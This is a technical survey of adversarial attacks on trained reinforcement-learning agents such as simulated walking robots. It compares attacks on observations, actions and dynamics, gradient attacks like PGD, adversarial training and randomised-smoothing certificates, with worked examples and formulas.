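# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents compared by target, correlation over time and physical feasibility

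## Where an attacker can interfere with a trained agent, and how attacks are compared

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to earn as much reward as possible over time. Engineers use the method for programs that play video games, for simulated driving and for robots that walk. The trained machine, called an agent, usually makes its decisions with a neural network. Small, carefully chosen changes to a neural network's input are known to be able to alter its output a great deal, and making such a change deliberately is called an adversarial attack. Researchers first studied these attacks on image classifiers and then found that they also work on trained agents, where an attacker has more places to interfere. The attacker can change the agent's input, the actions it sends out, or the physical world in which those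 actions take effect.

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) sorts more than 50 papers on attacks and defences, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews work from 2021 to 2025. Results are hard to compare across papers because one team falsifies the screen of a video game, another pushes a simulated robot, and each picks its own limit on what the attacker may do. Attacks can still be compared by what the attacker changes, how freely the change may vary from one step to the next, and whether anyone or anything could produce it outside a simulator. The comparison covers trained agents in use and leaves out the poisoning of training and hostile opponents in games.

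### The control loop

At any instant, a walking robot and its surroundings are in some state, which includes the position of the trunk, the speed of each joint and which feet touch the ground. Sensors measure part of this state, and their readings are the observation. The policy, a function that is usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action, such as a torque for each motor. The torques, the robot's weight and the floor's grip then produce the next state, and the step ends with a reward, perhaps the distance covered minus a penalty for energy use. This loop may run fifty times a second.

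Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process:

$$\Omega = (S, A, T, R, X, O)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state; for the robot, it is the physics. $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the reward, $X$ the set of observations, and $O(x\mid s)$ the probability that state $s$ produces observation $x$. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run, from the start to a fall or a time limit):

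$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Most attackers want the return to be low.

If the sensors reveal the whole state, $X$ and $O$ are unnecessary and the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process $(S,A,T,R)$. Many papers on attacks assume this and write $s$ for the policy's input.

### Three places to interfere

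With that shorthand, an observation attack adds a perturbation $p_t$ to the policy's input and leaves the true state alone:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+p_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

For example, if a false tilt reading shows a level trunk leaning left, the policy moves the legs to correct for the lean.

An action attack comes after the decision. The policy sends the right torque and the motor delivers another:

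$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t+p_t)$$

A dynamics attack changes how the world responds, through a shove, a slippery floor or a heavier load, so that a different transition function $\tilde T$ takes the place of $T$:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim\tilde T(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

An action attack can be rewritten as a dynamics attack. Adding a perturbation $p$ to the action $a$ is equivalent to replacing the transition function $T$ with $\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)=T(s'\mid s,a+p)$. The policy still sends $a$, but the environment responds as though its physics had changed. Schott and colleagues give the example of a car whose policy picks a steering angle $\alpha$ while the wheels turn by $\alpha+\epsilon$. The effect on the policy is the same as if the car handled differently. Their taxonomy therefore has two classes, observation and dynamics, where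 others have three.

The substitution does not always work in reverse because, as Schott and colleagues acknowledge, perturbing the action can produce only some of the possible changes in dynamics. While all of the robot's feet are off the ground, its motors can move the legs relative to the trunk but cannot change the robot's total momentum, whereas an outside shove can. A policy trained against altered torques is therefore not necessarily prepared for shoves. Merging the two classes also hides a practical difference, since altering a torque command requires access to the wiring or software between policy and motor, while a shove requires only physical contact. Both are good reasons to treat action attacks as a separate class.

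Observation attacks affect the environment less directly than attacks on actions or dynamics. A false reading affects later states only if it changes the policy's decision at that step, such as the torques it applies. Altered dynamics change the next state directly, even when the attack lasts a single step.

The 2024 survey by Schott and colleagues also divides the dynamics class by when the attacker acts. The attacker can alter the action, the state just before the physics runs, the transition function itself, or the state just after the physics runs. If an attacker shifts the robot after the policy has chosen its torques but before the physics runs, those torques were chosen for a state that no longer holds. The policy can react to a shift made after the physics runs, because the next observation includes it.

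Having four entry points also makes it hard to measure attacks on a common scale. Ideally, researchers would limit how far the attacked state may lie from the state that would otherwise have followed. Most simulation environments offer no way to replay a step and measure that distance, so researchers usually limit the attacker's input instead. For the walking robot, one paper might state this limit in newtons and another as a percentage of body mass, with no obvious way to convert between them.

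Other authors classify attacks differently. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish attacks on observations from attacks on transition dynamics. Wu and colleagues sort attacks into four classes by whether they target the state, reward, action or model (the network's structure and weights). Their reward class does not apply to a trained agent, because the reward function is used only during training. Demontis and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker can do, such as alter the environment or tamper with sensors, which is closer to how a security engineer would approach the problem.

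| Interference with the walking robot | Schott and colleagues (2024) | Pan and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tilt reading | observation | observation | state |
| Motor delivers a different torque | dynamics | not treated | action |
| Shove, slippery floor, extra load | dynamics | transition dynamics | state |

The "state" column entry is awkward because it groups a sensor that gives false readings with a slippery floor, although a better sensor would fix only the false readings. The altered environments that Wu and colleagues discuss under that heading also all involve interference during training, so they offer little help to a designer worried about a robot already in use.

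### Why one error leads to others

An agent's mistake affects its later decisions, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph starts afresh on the next. If a wrong torque leaves a robot leaning, the robot must make its next decision from that position, and even the correct torque may not be enough to recover. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe perturbations whose effects compound over a run. They give the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, where many nearby states lead to similar futures, the agent can recover even if an attacker removes nearly all of its information. On the bridge, the same interference makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. The size of a perturbation is therefore a rather poor guide to the harm it will do.

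It also follows that changing an action and lowering the return are different achievements, and attackers aim at one or the other. Some look for the perturbation that moves the policy's output as far as possible from normal,

$$\max_{\lVert p\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(\pi(s+p),\,\pi(s)\big)$$

where $L$ measures the difference between two outputs. This needs one observation and no forecast, which makes it the easier calculation. But a large change in torque can be harmless while a foot swings through the air, and a small one at touchdown can end in a fall. Other attackers minimise the expected return over the whole episode, which means taking account of states that have not happened yet. Wu and colleagues note that the effect of an attack may need several steps to appear, and that this complicates judging whether it worked. A test that counts altered actions will miss some of the damage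 and report some that never occurs.

### How large, and how fast

Nearly every attack limits the size of the perturbation at each step to a budget $\varepsilon$, so that $\lVert p_t\rVert\le\varepsilon$. What a given budget allows depends on the norm used to measure size. The $L_\infty$ norm limits each sensor reading separately, while the $L_2$ norm limits the square root of the summed squares. For example, HalfCheetah, a standard two-legged running robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, which much of this research uses, supplies 17 readings. A budget of 0.1 in $L_\infty$ therefore permits a perturbation of up to $0.1\times\sqrt{17}\approx0.41$ in $L_2$, about four times what a paper reporting a budget of 0.1 in $L_2$ would allow.

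Budgets also matter for defence. Adversarial training trains or fine-tunes a policy while an attacker perturbs it, so the trainer must choose the attacker's strength. In tests on HalfCheetah with falsified observations, Schott and colleagues found that policies trained against one fixed strength resisted attacks of about that strength, but the benefit did not carry over well to much weaker or much stronger attacks.

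A budget for each step leaves open what happens between steps. There are three cases:

- **Free at each step.** The only limit is $\lVert p_t\rVert\le\varepsilon$. The perturbation can point left now and right a fiftieth of a second later.
- **Limited change per step.** The attacker must also respect $\lVert p_t-p_{t-1}\rVert\le\delta$, so the perturbation drifts.
- **Fixed for the episode.** The attacker chooses one $p$ at the start and keeps it, as with a load strapped to the robot's back.

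The limit $\delta$ connects them. The perturbation is fixed at $\delta=0$, and the limit no longer binds once $\delta$ reaches $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the budget. Between these values, a useful measure is the reversal time, $2\varepsilon/\delta$ rounded up, which is the number of steps an attacker needs to move the perturbation from one end of its range to the other. Suppose an attacker can push the robot sideways with up to 20 newtons in either direction and change the push by at most 2 newtons per step. Reversing the push from one extreme to the other takes 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds at fifty steps a second, compared with one step for an attacker who can choose the push freely each time.

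Schott and colleagues make a similar division and describe the problems at each extreme. An attacker who is free at each step can pick the worst disturbance for every state and action separately (known as rectangular uncertainty), and training against this can produce excessively pessimistic policies or fail altogether. A disturbance that stays fixed for the episode usually leaves the task solvable, but may not reveal weaknesses that only show when the disturbance arrives at the right moment. Domain randomisation also normally sets disturbances once per episode, but the trainer draws mass, friction, noise or pushes at random, and no attacker selects the worst of them. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) adopts fixed disturbances for feasibility and limits the attacker to static changes that the original environment could have reached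 anyway. Such changes are hard to notice, and can also arise by accident when an agent is used somewhere different from where it was trained.

Whether an attacker plans ahead is separate from how fast the perturbation may change, but the published labels make the two easy to confuse. Demontis and colleagues label attacks "sequential" when they depend on the current or previous state, and note that these are harder to carry out because the attacker must know or predict the states leading to the intended one. The "temporal dependency" column in Pan and colleagues' summary of attacks records whether the attacker computes a perturbation for each video frame independently or uses the similarity of neighbouring frames to save computation. Neither label limits how fast a perturbation may change. An attacker who can change the perturbation freely at each step may plan, for example by waiting until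 the robot stands on one foot, or may always choose what disturbs the present action most. Even an attacker limited to a single fixed load can plan, by working out in advance which load will do the most harm over the whole walk.

### Whether it could happen outside a simulator

An attack's feasibility depends first on what the attacker can access and what the attacker knows. Demontis and colleagues distinguish tampering with a sensor from placing a printed sticker in the scene, which changes the camera's image without access to the camera. An attack that adds numbers directly to the policy's input requires access to the data between sensor and policy, whether or not the paper mentions this requirement.

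On the side of knowledge, a white-box attacker has the victim's network and can compute its gradients, meaning the directions in which a small change of input alters the output fastest. A black-box attacker does not. Pan and colleagues distinguish two ways around this. The attacker can train a substitute network, attack that, and hope the perturbation transfers to the real one. Or the attacker can send inputs to the victim and watch the outputs, which is realistic when a company ships a working copy of the agent to its customers. The price is in queries. Estimating a gradient by nudging each input up and down takes $2d$ queries for $d$ inputs: 34 for HalfCheetah's 17 readings, but 14,112 for a single grey image of 84 by 84 pixels. Pan and colleagues rate the plain version of this method too slow to run in real time. (Usage varies here. Demontis and colleagues reserve "black-box" for an attacker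 who knows nothing about the system and call partial knowledge "gray-box".)

Demontis and colleagues concede that white-box access is often unrealistic, but they value it as a worst-case test that puts an empirical upper bound on the loss of performance. Calling it an upper bound is slightly too strong, because a particular white-box attack shows that the return can fall at least this far, and a better attack with the same access might lower it further.

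Physical feasibility also depends on the size and speed of a change. In a simulator, an experimenter can set any variable to any value at every step. Real motors have a maximum torque and take time to reach it, and a load on a robot's back cannot switch between zero and five kilograms every fiftieth of a second. An electronic signal has no such inertia, so an attacker who controls the data channel could in principle make a falsified reading jump at every step. The same rapid change may therefore be plausible for one target and implausible for another, and a budget that limits only size does not distinguish the two cases.

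The last consideration is where the researchers demonstrated the attack: in simulation, on hardware, or against a machine in ordinary operation. Most demonstrations use simulation. In Wu and colleagues' table of 24 papers, almost all the test environments are games, grid worlds and simulators, and six of the papers use MuJoCo or a multi-agent version of it. Pan and colleagues tested a printed patch on a toy robot that steers by camera, and believed in 2022 that they were the first to attack a physical robot of this kind. A laboratory test on hardware counts for more than a simulated one because it shows that the perturbation is physically possible, but it does not show that an outsider could get the access the experimenters gave themselves.

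## PGD and other gradient attacks on single observations

The simplest observation attacks perturb one set of sensor readings at a time, using the network's gradient to choose the perturbation. The gradient has one entry for each reading, and the attacker can use its sign and size to decide whether to raise that reading, lower it or leave it alone. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers in 2014, and Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied gradient attacks to trained agents in 2017. In their 2026 preprint, Schott and colleagues count the 2017 study among the early work showing that policies can be highly sensitive to small input changes.

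### From one gradient step to many

FGSM starts from a loss $L(s)$ that the attacker wants to increase, and moves every reading by the whole budget in whichever direction increases it:

$$s'=s+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s)\big)$$

This takes a single gradient calculation. It assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate up to the edge of the budget, which is only roughly true because the gradient changes as the input changes.

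Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues used against classifiers in 2017, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$s^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(s^{k}+\kappa\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s^{k})\big)\Big)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which replaces any point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the steps so far add up to a perturbation of $(-0.09,\,0.12)$ on two readings. If the budget limits each reading separately, the projection reduces only the second number, giving $(-0.09,\,0.10)$. If the budget limits Euclidean length, the perturbation is 0.15 long, and the projection scales both numbers down, giving $(-0.06,\,0.08)$.

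PGD takes all its steps on a single observation. The attacker runs them after the sensors produce an observation and before the policy selects an action, then starts again on the next observation. A simulator can be paused during this computation, but a robot that makes fifty decisions a second leaves at most 20 milliseconds to read the sensors, calculate every gradient and write the result back.

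### What the attacker differentiates

The choice of loss depends on the kind of agent. A deep Q-network (DQN), which suits tasks with few possible actions, estimates the return that would follow each action (its Q-value) and takes the action with the highest Q-value. Selecting the highest is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so attackers differentiate the Q-values instead. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) run PGD towards each available action. Among the actions they can induce, they keep the one with the lowest Q-value for the true observation.

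Many agents that control motors, where an action is a set of continuous torques, have an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the return that will follow a given action in a given state. An attacker can differentiate the actor alone and try to change the action as much as possible. However, the distance between the attacked action and the normal action is at its minimum when the perturbation is zero, so the gradient there is zero and gives the attack no starting direction. Schott and colleagues' FGM_C attack avoids this problem by drawing a random target action extremely close to the normal one and differentiating the distance to that target.

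The alternative is to differentiate the critic through the actor. Schott and colleagues call this attack FGM_QAC:

$$x'=x-\eta\,\frac{\nabla_x\,\tilde q\big(x^{\perp},\mu_{\tilde\pi}(x)\big)}{\big\lVert\nabla_x\,\tilde q\big(x^{\perp},\mu_{\tilde\pi}(x)\big)\big\rVert_2},\qquad x^{\perp}=\mathrm{stopgrad}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the observation, $\mu_{\tilde\pi}(x)$ the actor's mean action, $\tilde q$ the critic and $\eta$ the size of the attack, which is the budget $\varepsilon$ in other notation. The "stopgrad" mark means that the calculation treats the critic's own copy of the observation as a constant. By the chain rule, the gradient is then the product of two terms:

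$$\nabla_x\tilde q=\Big(\frac{\partial\mu_{\tilde\pi}(x)}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_a\,\tilde q(x,a)\Big|_{a=\mu_{\tilde\pi}(x)}$$

The right-hand term gives the change in torque that would reduce the return most, and the left-hand term gives the false reading that produces that change. Holding the critic's copy constant matters because a false reading does not change the robot's true state. Otherwise, the gradient would also follow directions that only lower the critic's estimate of the robot's situation without harming the robot.

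FGM_QAC therefore targets the return, while FGM_C targets the action. FGM_C may favour a large change in torque that barely reduces the return, whereas FGM_QAC would give that change little weight if the critic is accurate. Unlike trained attackers, however, FGM_QAC still chooses each perturbation separately, without preparing for later ones.

### Equal budgets of unequal strength

FGM_QAC divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, whereas FGSM takes only the signs, so the same $\varepsilon$ produces different perturbations. Suppose an observation has two readings, and the gradient of the critic's value with respect to them is $(0.6,\,-0.8)$. The attacker wants to lower the value with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

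Under the maximum norm, $L_\infty$, each reading may move by 0.1, so the best perturbation is $(-0.1,\,0.1)$. To first order, the value changes by

$$0.6\times(-0.1)+(-0.8)\times 0.1=-0.14$$

Under the Euclidean norm, $L_2$, the best perturbation points straight down the gradient. The gradient's length is $\sqrt{0.36+0.64}=1$, so the perturbation is $(-0.06,\,0.08)$, and the value changes by

$$0.6\times(-0.06)+(-0.8)\times 0.08=-0.10$$

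The attacker with the maximum-norm budget does 40% more damage with the same $\varepsilon$. In general, the first-order loss is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries in the maximum norm, and $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's length in the Euclidean norm. The two losses are equal if only one reading matters. If all $d$ readings matter equally, the maximum-norm loss is $\sqrt d$ times larger, which is 84 times larger for a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels. Converting between norms therefore requires knowing both the number of inputs and how the gradient is spread across them.

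### Freedom and access

These methods attack observations. They usually choose each step's perturbation independently of the last, so the perturbation can reverse in one step. Some experimenters change the form of the budget but still leave successive perturbations independent. Wang and colleagues set one total budget for the whole episode and carry any unused part forward to the next step.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, test agents that decide from several recent observations at once. They let the attacker alter each observation only when it first arrives, and the altered version stays in the agent's memory for the next few decisions. They consider this realistic because an attacker who can reach the sensors cannot necessarily rewrite what the agent has stored.

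The attacks require gradients as well as write access to the data between sensor and policy. FGM_QAC requires both the actor and the critic, but a deployed robot doesn't need its critic, which is used only in training. An attacker who had copied the robot's software might therefore find only the actor and have to train a critic separately.

Wang and colleagues argue that observation attacks are more practical than attacks on actions or on the network's weights, because sensor data are generally easier to tamper with. This is plausible for crude interference, and a printed pattern in front of a camera requires no access to the data. It is less convincing for exact perturbations computed from gradients. An attacker who can overwrite 17 readings 50 times a second, between the sensors and the policy, may well be able to overwrite the torque commands too.

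### Making the policy less sensitive

The chain rule above suggests a defence. If the actor's output hardly changes when its input does, the term $\partial\mu/\partial x$ is small and a false reading has little effect, whatever the critic's gradient. Smoothness regularisation adds a penalty for sensitivity to the ordinary training loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\max_{\lVert p\rVert\le\varepsilon} D\big(\pi_\theta(s),\,\pi_\theta(s+p)\big)\Big]$$

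$D$ measures the difference between two outputs, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. The inner maximization is itself an attack on a single observation, and the trainer has to solve it at least approximately throughout training.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) review two versions from 2020 in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. Shen and colleagues penalise the squared distance between the actions at neighbouring states or, for policies that choose actions at random, a divergence between the two action distributions. Zhang and colleagues offer several penalties, and either bound the inner maximum with a mathematical relaxation or search for it with a noisy gradient method.

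The penalty applies to changes in action, so it has the same limitation as FGM_C. It discourages a strong response to a small change in the readings even when the task requires one, such as when a foot touches the ground slightly early. A large $\lambda$ makes the policy resistant to attack but slow to react.

### Training against attacks of the right size

The main difficulty in adversarial training is choosing the attack size, because training at one fixed size protects poorly against much weaker or stronger attacks. Schott and colleagues propose varying the size according to how much return the agent could still earn.

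They call an attack $\xi$ reward-preserving at level $\alpha$ if, for a state $s$ and action $a$, the best policy adapted to that attack can still reach

$$Q_{\xi}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{normal}}(s,a)-Q_{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

$Q_{\mathrm{normal}}$ is the best achievable return without an attack, and $Q_{\mathrm{worst}}$ is the best achievable return under the most damaging attack allowed. If these are 100 and 20, then at $\alpha=0.6$ a return of at least 68 must remain possible. Setting $\alpha=1$ rules out any lasting harm, while $\alpha=0$ allows any attack within the budget. The condition therefore allows large perturbations on open ground but only smaller ones on the narrow bridge.

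The level also sets how cautious the agent should become. Under some simplifying assumptions, a safer action replaces a riskier one when its gain in the worst case exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its loss in normal conditions. At $\alpha=0.6$ that factor is 1.5, so normal performance counts for more than the worst case. If the budget is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, $Q_{\mathrm{worst}}$ is the same for every action, and no action looks safer than another. The agent can then still learn to recover from false readings, but it has no reason to avoid the bridge.

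None of these quantities is available for a robot with a neural network, so Schott and colleagues estimate them. They replace the ideal policy with a slowly updated copy of the agent, and an additional critic predicts the return from inputs that include the attack size. At each step, the procedure tries 40 sizes and sets the limit at the largest one whose predicted return satisfies the condition. It then draws the actual size at random, so that about 1% of draws exceed the limit and the average is roughly a fifth of it. Because the method relies on estimates, the guarantee in the definition may not hold.

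Their experiment used a HalfCheetah-v5 agent that they had trained for 20 million steps with soft actor-critic (SAC). They then fine-tuned copies for 30 million steps under FGM_QAC attacks on observations, with Euclidean budgets and three random seeds per setting. Some copies were trained against a constant attack size, some against sizes drawn uniformly from a range, and some against the adaptive attack. For each seed, they averaged the return over 20 episodes per checkpoint, at attack sizes from 0 to 0.2.

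Training with random attack sizes gave broader protection than training with a constant size, and adaptive training did better still. Agents trained with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well across the whole range of attack sizes. The agent trained at 0.6 did best and also kept more of its normal performance. In the main text's comparison, it outperforms the others at every attack size above zero. The appendix shows that, at some sizes, agents trained for exactly that size did slightly better, but they did worse than the adaptive agent without an attack or under stronger attacks.

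The result supports the idea, but not yet for robots in general. It comes from a preprint that tested one simulated robot with three seeds and left attacks on the dynamics for later work. The adaptive method had three settings to tune by grid search and the simpler baselines had one, which gave the adaptive method more chances to score well. The appendix shows the same tendencies with FGM_C and random perturbations, but all the attacks tested take at most one gradient step. PGD or a trained attacker might find weaknesses that they miss. HalfCheetah is also a mild test of a method designed for narrow bridges, because its episodes do not end when the robot falls over.

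### What a certificate guarantees

Good results against known attacks leave open the chance that a better attack would succeed. A certificate closes that gap with a proof that no attacker within a stated budget can push performance below a stated level. The main technique for whole episodes is randomised smoothing. Before each decision, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its own observation:

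$$\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)=\pi(\cdot\mid s+\Delta),\qquad \Delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If an attacker shifts a reading by much less than $\sigma$, the policy receives nearly the same distribution of noisy readings as it would without the shift, so its results over many runs cannot differ much.

Kumar and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for an entire episode. Their attacker has a single Euclidean budget $B$ for all the perturbations together,

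$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\lVert p_t\rVert_2^2}\le B$$

and may spread it over the steps in any way, reacting to everything that has happened so far. If the smoothed agent reaches some level of return with probability at least $\rho$ when nobody attacks, then under any such attack the probability is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\rho)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the agent succeeds in 95% of normal runs. With $B=\sigma$ the guarantee is 74%, and with $B=2\sigma$ it is 36%. To bound the average return, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to every level of return and add up the results. They estimate the probabilities from 10,000 episodes, so the final figure holds with 95% confidence.

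Certificates for image classifiers assume that an attack shifts the noise distribution without changing its shape. An attacker who reacts to earlier noise breaks that assumption, so the proof had to handle adaptive attackers. Kumar and colleagues showed that a randomising attacker is no stronger than the best deterministic one, and that in the worst case over all possible environments, the attacker uses the whole attack budget on one number in the first observation. The bound is tight in the sense that some combination of environment and policy attains it, but it may be far too pessimistic for a particular robot.

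Earlier certificates covered single decisions. CARRL, which Lütjens and colleagues published in 2020, calculates a guaranteed lower bound on each action's Q-value and takes the action with the highest bound. The bound applies to the network's estimate of the return, not the return itself. Zhang and colleagues certify that an action does not change, but if the proof fails at even one step, there is no useful guarantee for the episode. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Pong, in which the paddle's movements matter far more when the ball is close, so a certificate on total reward can hold even if an attacker changes the unimportant moves.

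Kumar and colleagues tested the method on the games Pong and Freeway and on two small control tasks, including Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. On Pong and Cartpole, the guaranteed performance of smoothed agents was higher than the measured performance of undefended agents under attack. Under attack, the smoothed agents did much better than the guarantee, and the researchers could not tell whether the bound was loose or their attack was weak. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes overestimated robustness as a common problem and points to a 2024 smoothing method designed to reduce it.

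### Where the guarantee stops

The budget covers the whole episode, so longer tasks need more noise for the same guarantee. An attack of Euclidean size 0.1 at every step adds up to $0.1\times\sqrt{1000}\approx3.2$ over 1,000 steps. Keeping $B/\sigma$ at 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.2 on every reading, which is 32 times the size of the attack at each step, and few policies could function with that much noise. Kumar and colleagues certified a version of Pong that ends after one point, typically about 100 steps. For a full game, they found that the certificates "do not scale with the length of the game".

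The noise also lowers performance when there is no attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) compares several policies for guiding many agents to their goals without collisions. Smoothing with $\sigma=0.10$ cut every policy's success rate without an attack to about 65%. The team therefore deployed its policy without smoothing and kept the certificate to check that training had made the policy smooth. That is a reasonable use, but the guarantee applies to the smoothed policy and does not protect the deployed one.

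A certificate also concerns averages or probabilities over many runs, so a particular run can still end in a fall. The certificate depends on the environment used to sample the episodes. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the starting probability $\rho$ is wrong, and so is everything calculated from it. The proof does not cover shoves or altered torques.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has tried to raise the guaranteed return through training. Wang and colleagues observed that the usual preparation, training with the same noise that the agent will later add, does nothing directly to enlarge the certified budget. Their method, CAMP, widens the gap between the best and second-best actions. For Q-values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the best action at one step stays best if the perturbation satisfies

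$$\lVert p\rVert_2\le\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}\big(Q_{\mathrm{best}}\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(Q_{\mathrm{second}}\big)\Big]$$

With values of 0.9 and 0.6, the limit is about half of $\sigma$, and it falls to zero as the two values approach each other. Adding a penalty on the gap directly to DQN training made the network overestimate its Q-values. CAMP therefore trains a separate reference network with ordinary training, then trains the protected network to imitate the reference network's choices while widening the gap.

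CAMP raised the guaranteed return at given budgets in five simulated tasks, up to twice that of noise-trained agents, though the improvement was smaller in the video games. Each certificate was based on 10,000 runs. Training took roughly twice as long in most tasks, and the method handles only discrete actions, so it cannot be used to set a walking robot's torques. CAMP agents also remained vulnerable at moments when their two best actions were almost tied. On Cartpole, the smallest gap that Wang and colleagues recorded between those actions was at most about 0.0002 for CAMP, compared with zero for ordinary agents.

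Li and colleagues certify a different quantity. An average can hide occasional disasters, so they use a measure that also penalises variation in the return $G$:

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta G}\big]\approx\mathbb E[G]+\frac\beta2\,\mathrm{Var}[G],\qquad\beta<0$$

A more negative $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. Agents trained with moderate risk aversion generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained on the average alone, even when the certificate concerned the average. In a simulated lunar landing, the bounds improved as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. A possible explanation comes from a machine-maintenance problem, where a risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly false wear reading is less likely to change its decision. However, an agent that is too cautious pays for needless repairs.

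Li and colleagues describe their work as the first effort to improve certificates for trained agents instead of only deriving them, although CAMP had done so the year before. Li and colleagues also assume in their derivation that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. Kumar and colleagues proved that this is the worst case for their own bound, but Li and colleagues assume it for theirs. Their derivation therefore covers a false first reading but does not by itself establish protection against an attacker who falsifies readings throughout the episode.

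## Attackers trained to falsify a sequence of observations

The false reading that does the most harm at one step need not belong to the sequence that does the most harm over an episode. Suppose a rover drives for ten steps and is always either on a road or at the road's edge. The attacker picks a reading at each step, and the rover's policy responds to each reading in a fixed way:

| True state | Reading shown | Action | Reward | Next state |
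|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | true | drive on | 10 | road |
| road | false: obstacle ahead | brake | 4 | road |
| road | false: drifting left | swerve right | 6 | edge |
| edge | true | steer back | 10 | road |
| edge | false: on the road | drive on | 0 | ditch, episode ends |

Without an attack, the rover earns 100. An attacker who always picks the reading that leads to the lowest immediate reward makes it brake ten times, which reduces the return to 40. A better attacker lets the rover earn 6 by swerving and then hides the edge from it, so it earns nothing more.

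A gradient attack through the critic, such as FGM_QAC, can fail in the same way. A critic trained without an attacker estimates the return as if every later reading will be true, so it values braking at 4 + 90 = 94 and swerving at 6 + 90 = 96. The estimate for swerving assumes that the rover will return safely from the edge. Braking therefore looks slightly more damaging, and the attack never gets the rover to the edge. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls such attackers "myopic" and contrasts them with one that leads the agent step by step into a trap.

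### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave the problem its standard form in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). A state-adversarial Markov decision process adds one element to the ordinary kind:

$$(S,A,B,R,T,\gamma)$$

When the true state is $s$, the attacker $\nu$ can show the agent any state in a set $B(s)$, which usually contains every state within the budget $\varepsilon$ of $s$. The attacker draws a false state $\hat s\sim\nu(\cdot\mid s)$ from this set, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$. The reward and the next state still depend on the true $s$.

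If the policy is fixed and memoryless, meaning that it uses only the current observation, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its "action" is the false state it shows, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and its transition function combines the victim with the physics:

$$\hat T(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)$$

A large penalty rules out false states outside $B(s)$. Finding the best attacker is therefore a reinforcement learning problem, and by standard theory a best attacker exists under mild conditions. For the rover, working backwards is enough to find it. The edge is worth 0 to the agent once the attacker can hide it, so swerving is worth 6 + 0 = 6.

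The defender's problem is harder. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some memoryless policy does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist when an attacker falsifies the observations. One example is a one-step task that starts in state L or state R. The agent earns a reward of 1 for choosing the matching action, left or right, and the attacker can show either state as the other.

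- A policy that trusts the reading earns 0 from both states, because the attacker swaps them.
- A policy that always goes left earns 1 from L and 0 from R, and one that always goes right does the reverse.
- A coin flip earns 0.5 from both.

To earn 1 from L, a policy must go left whatever it sees, but then it earns nothing from R, so no policy can be best from both. The task also shows that randomness can help under attack, although it is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process. A three-state example in the 2020 paper has the same pattern over a long run. The best normal policy earns 100 without an attack and 0 with one, while flipping a coin earns 50 under attack.

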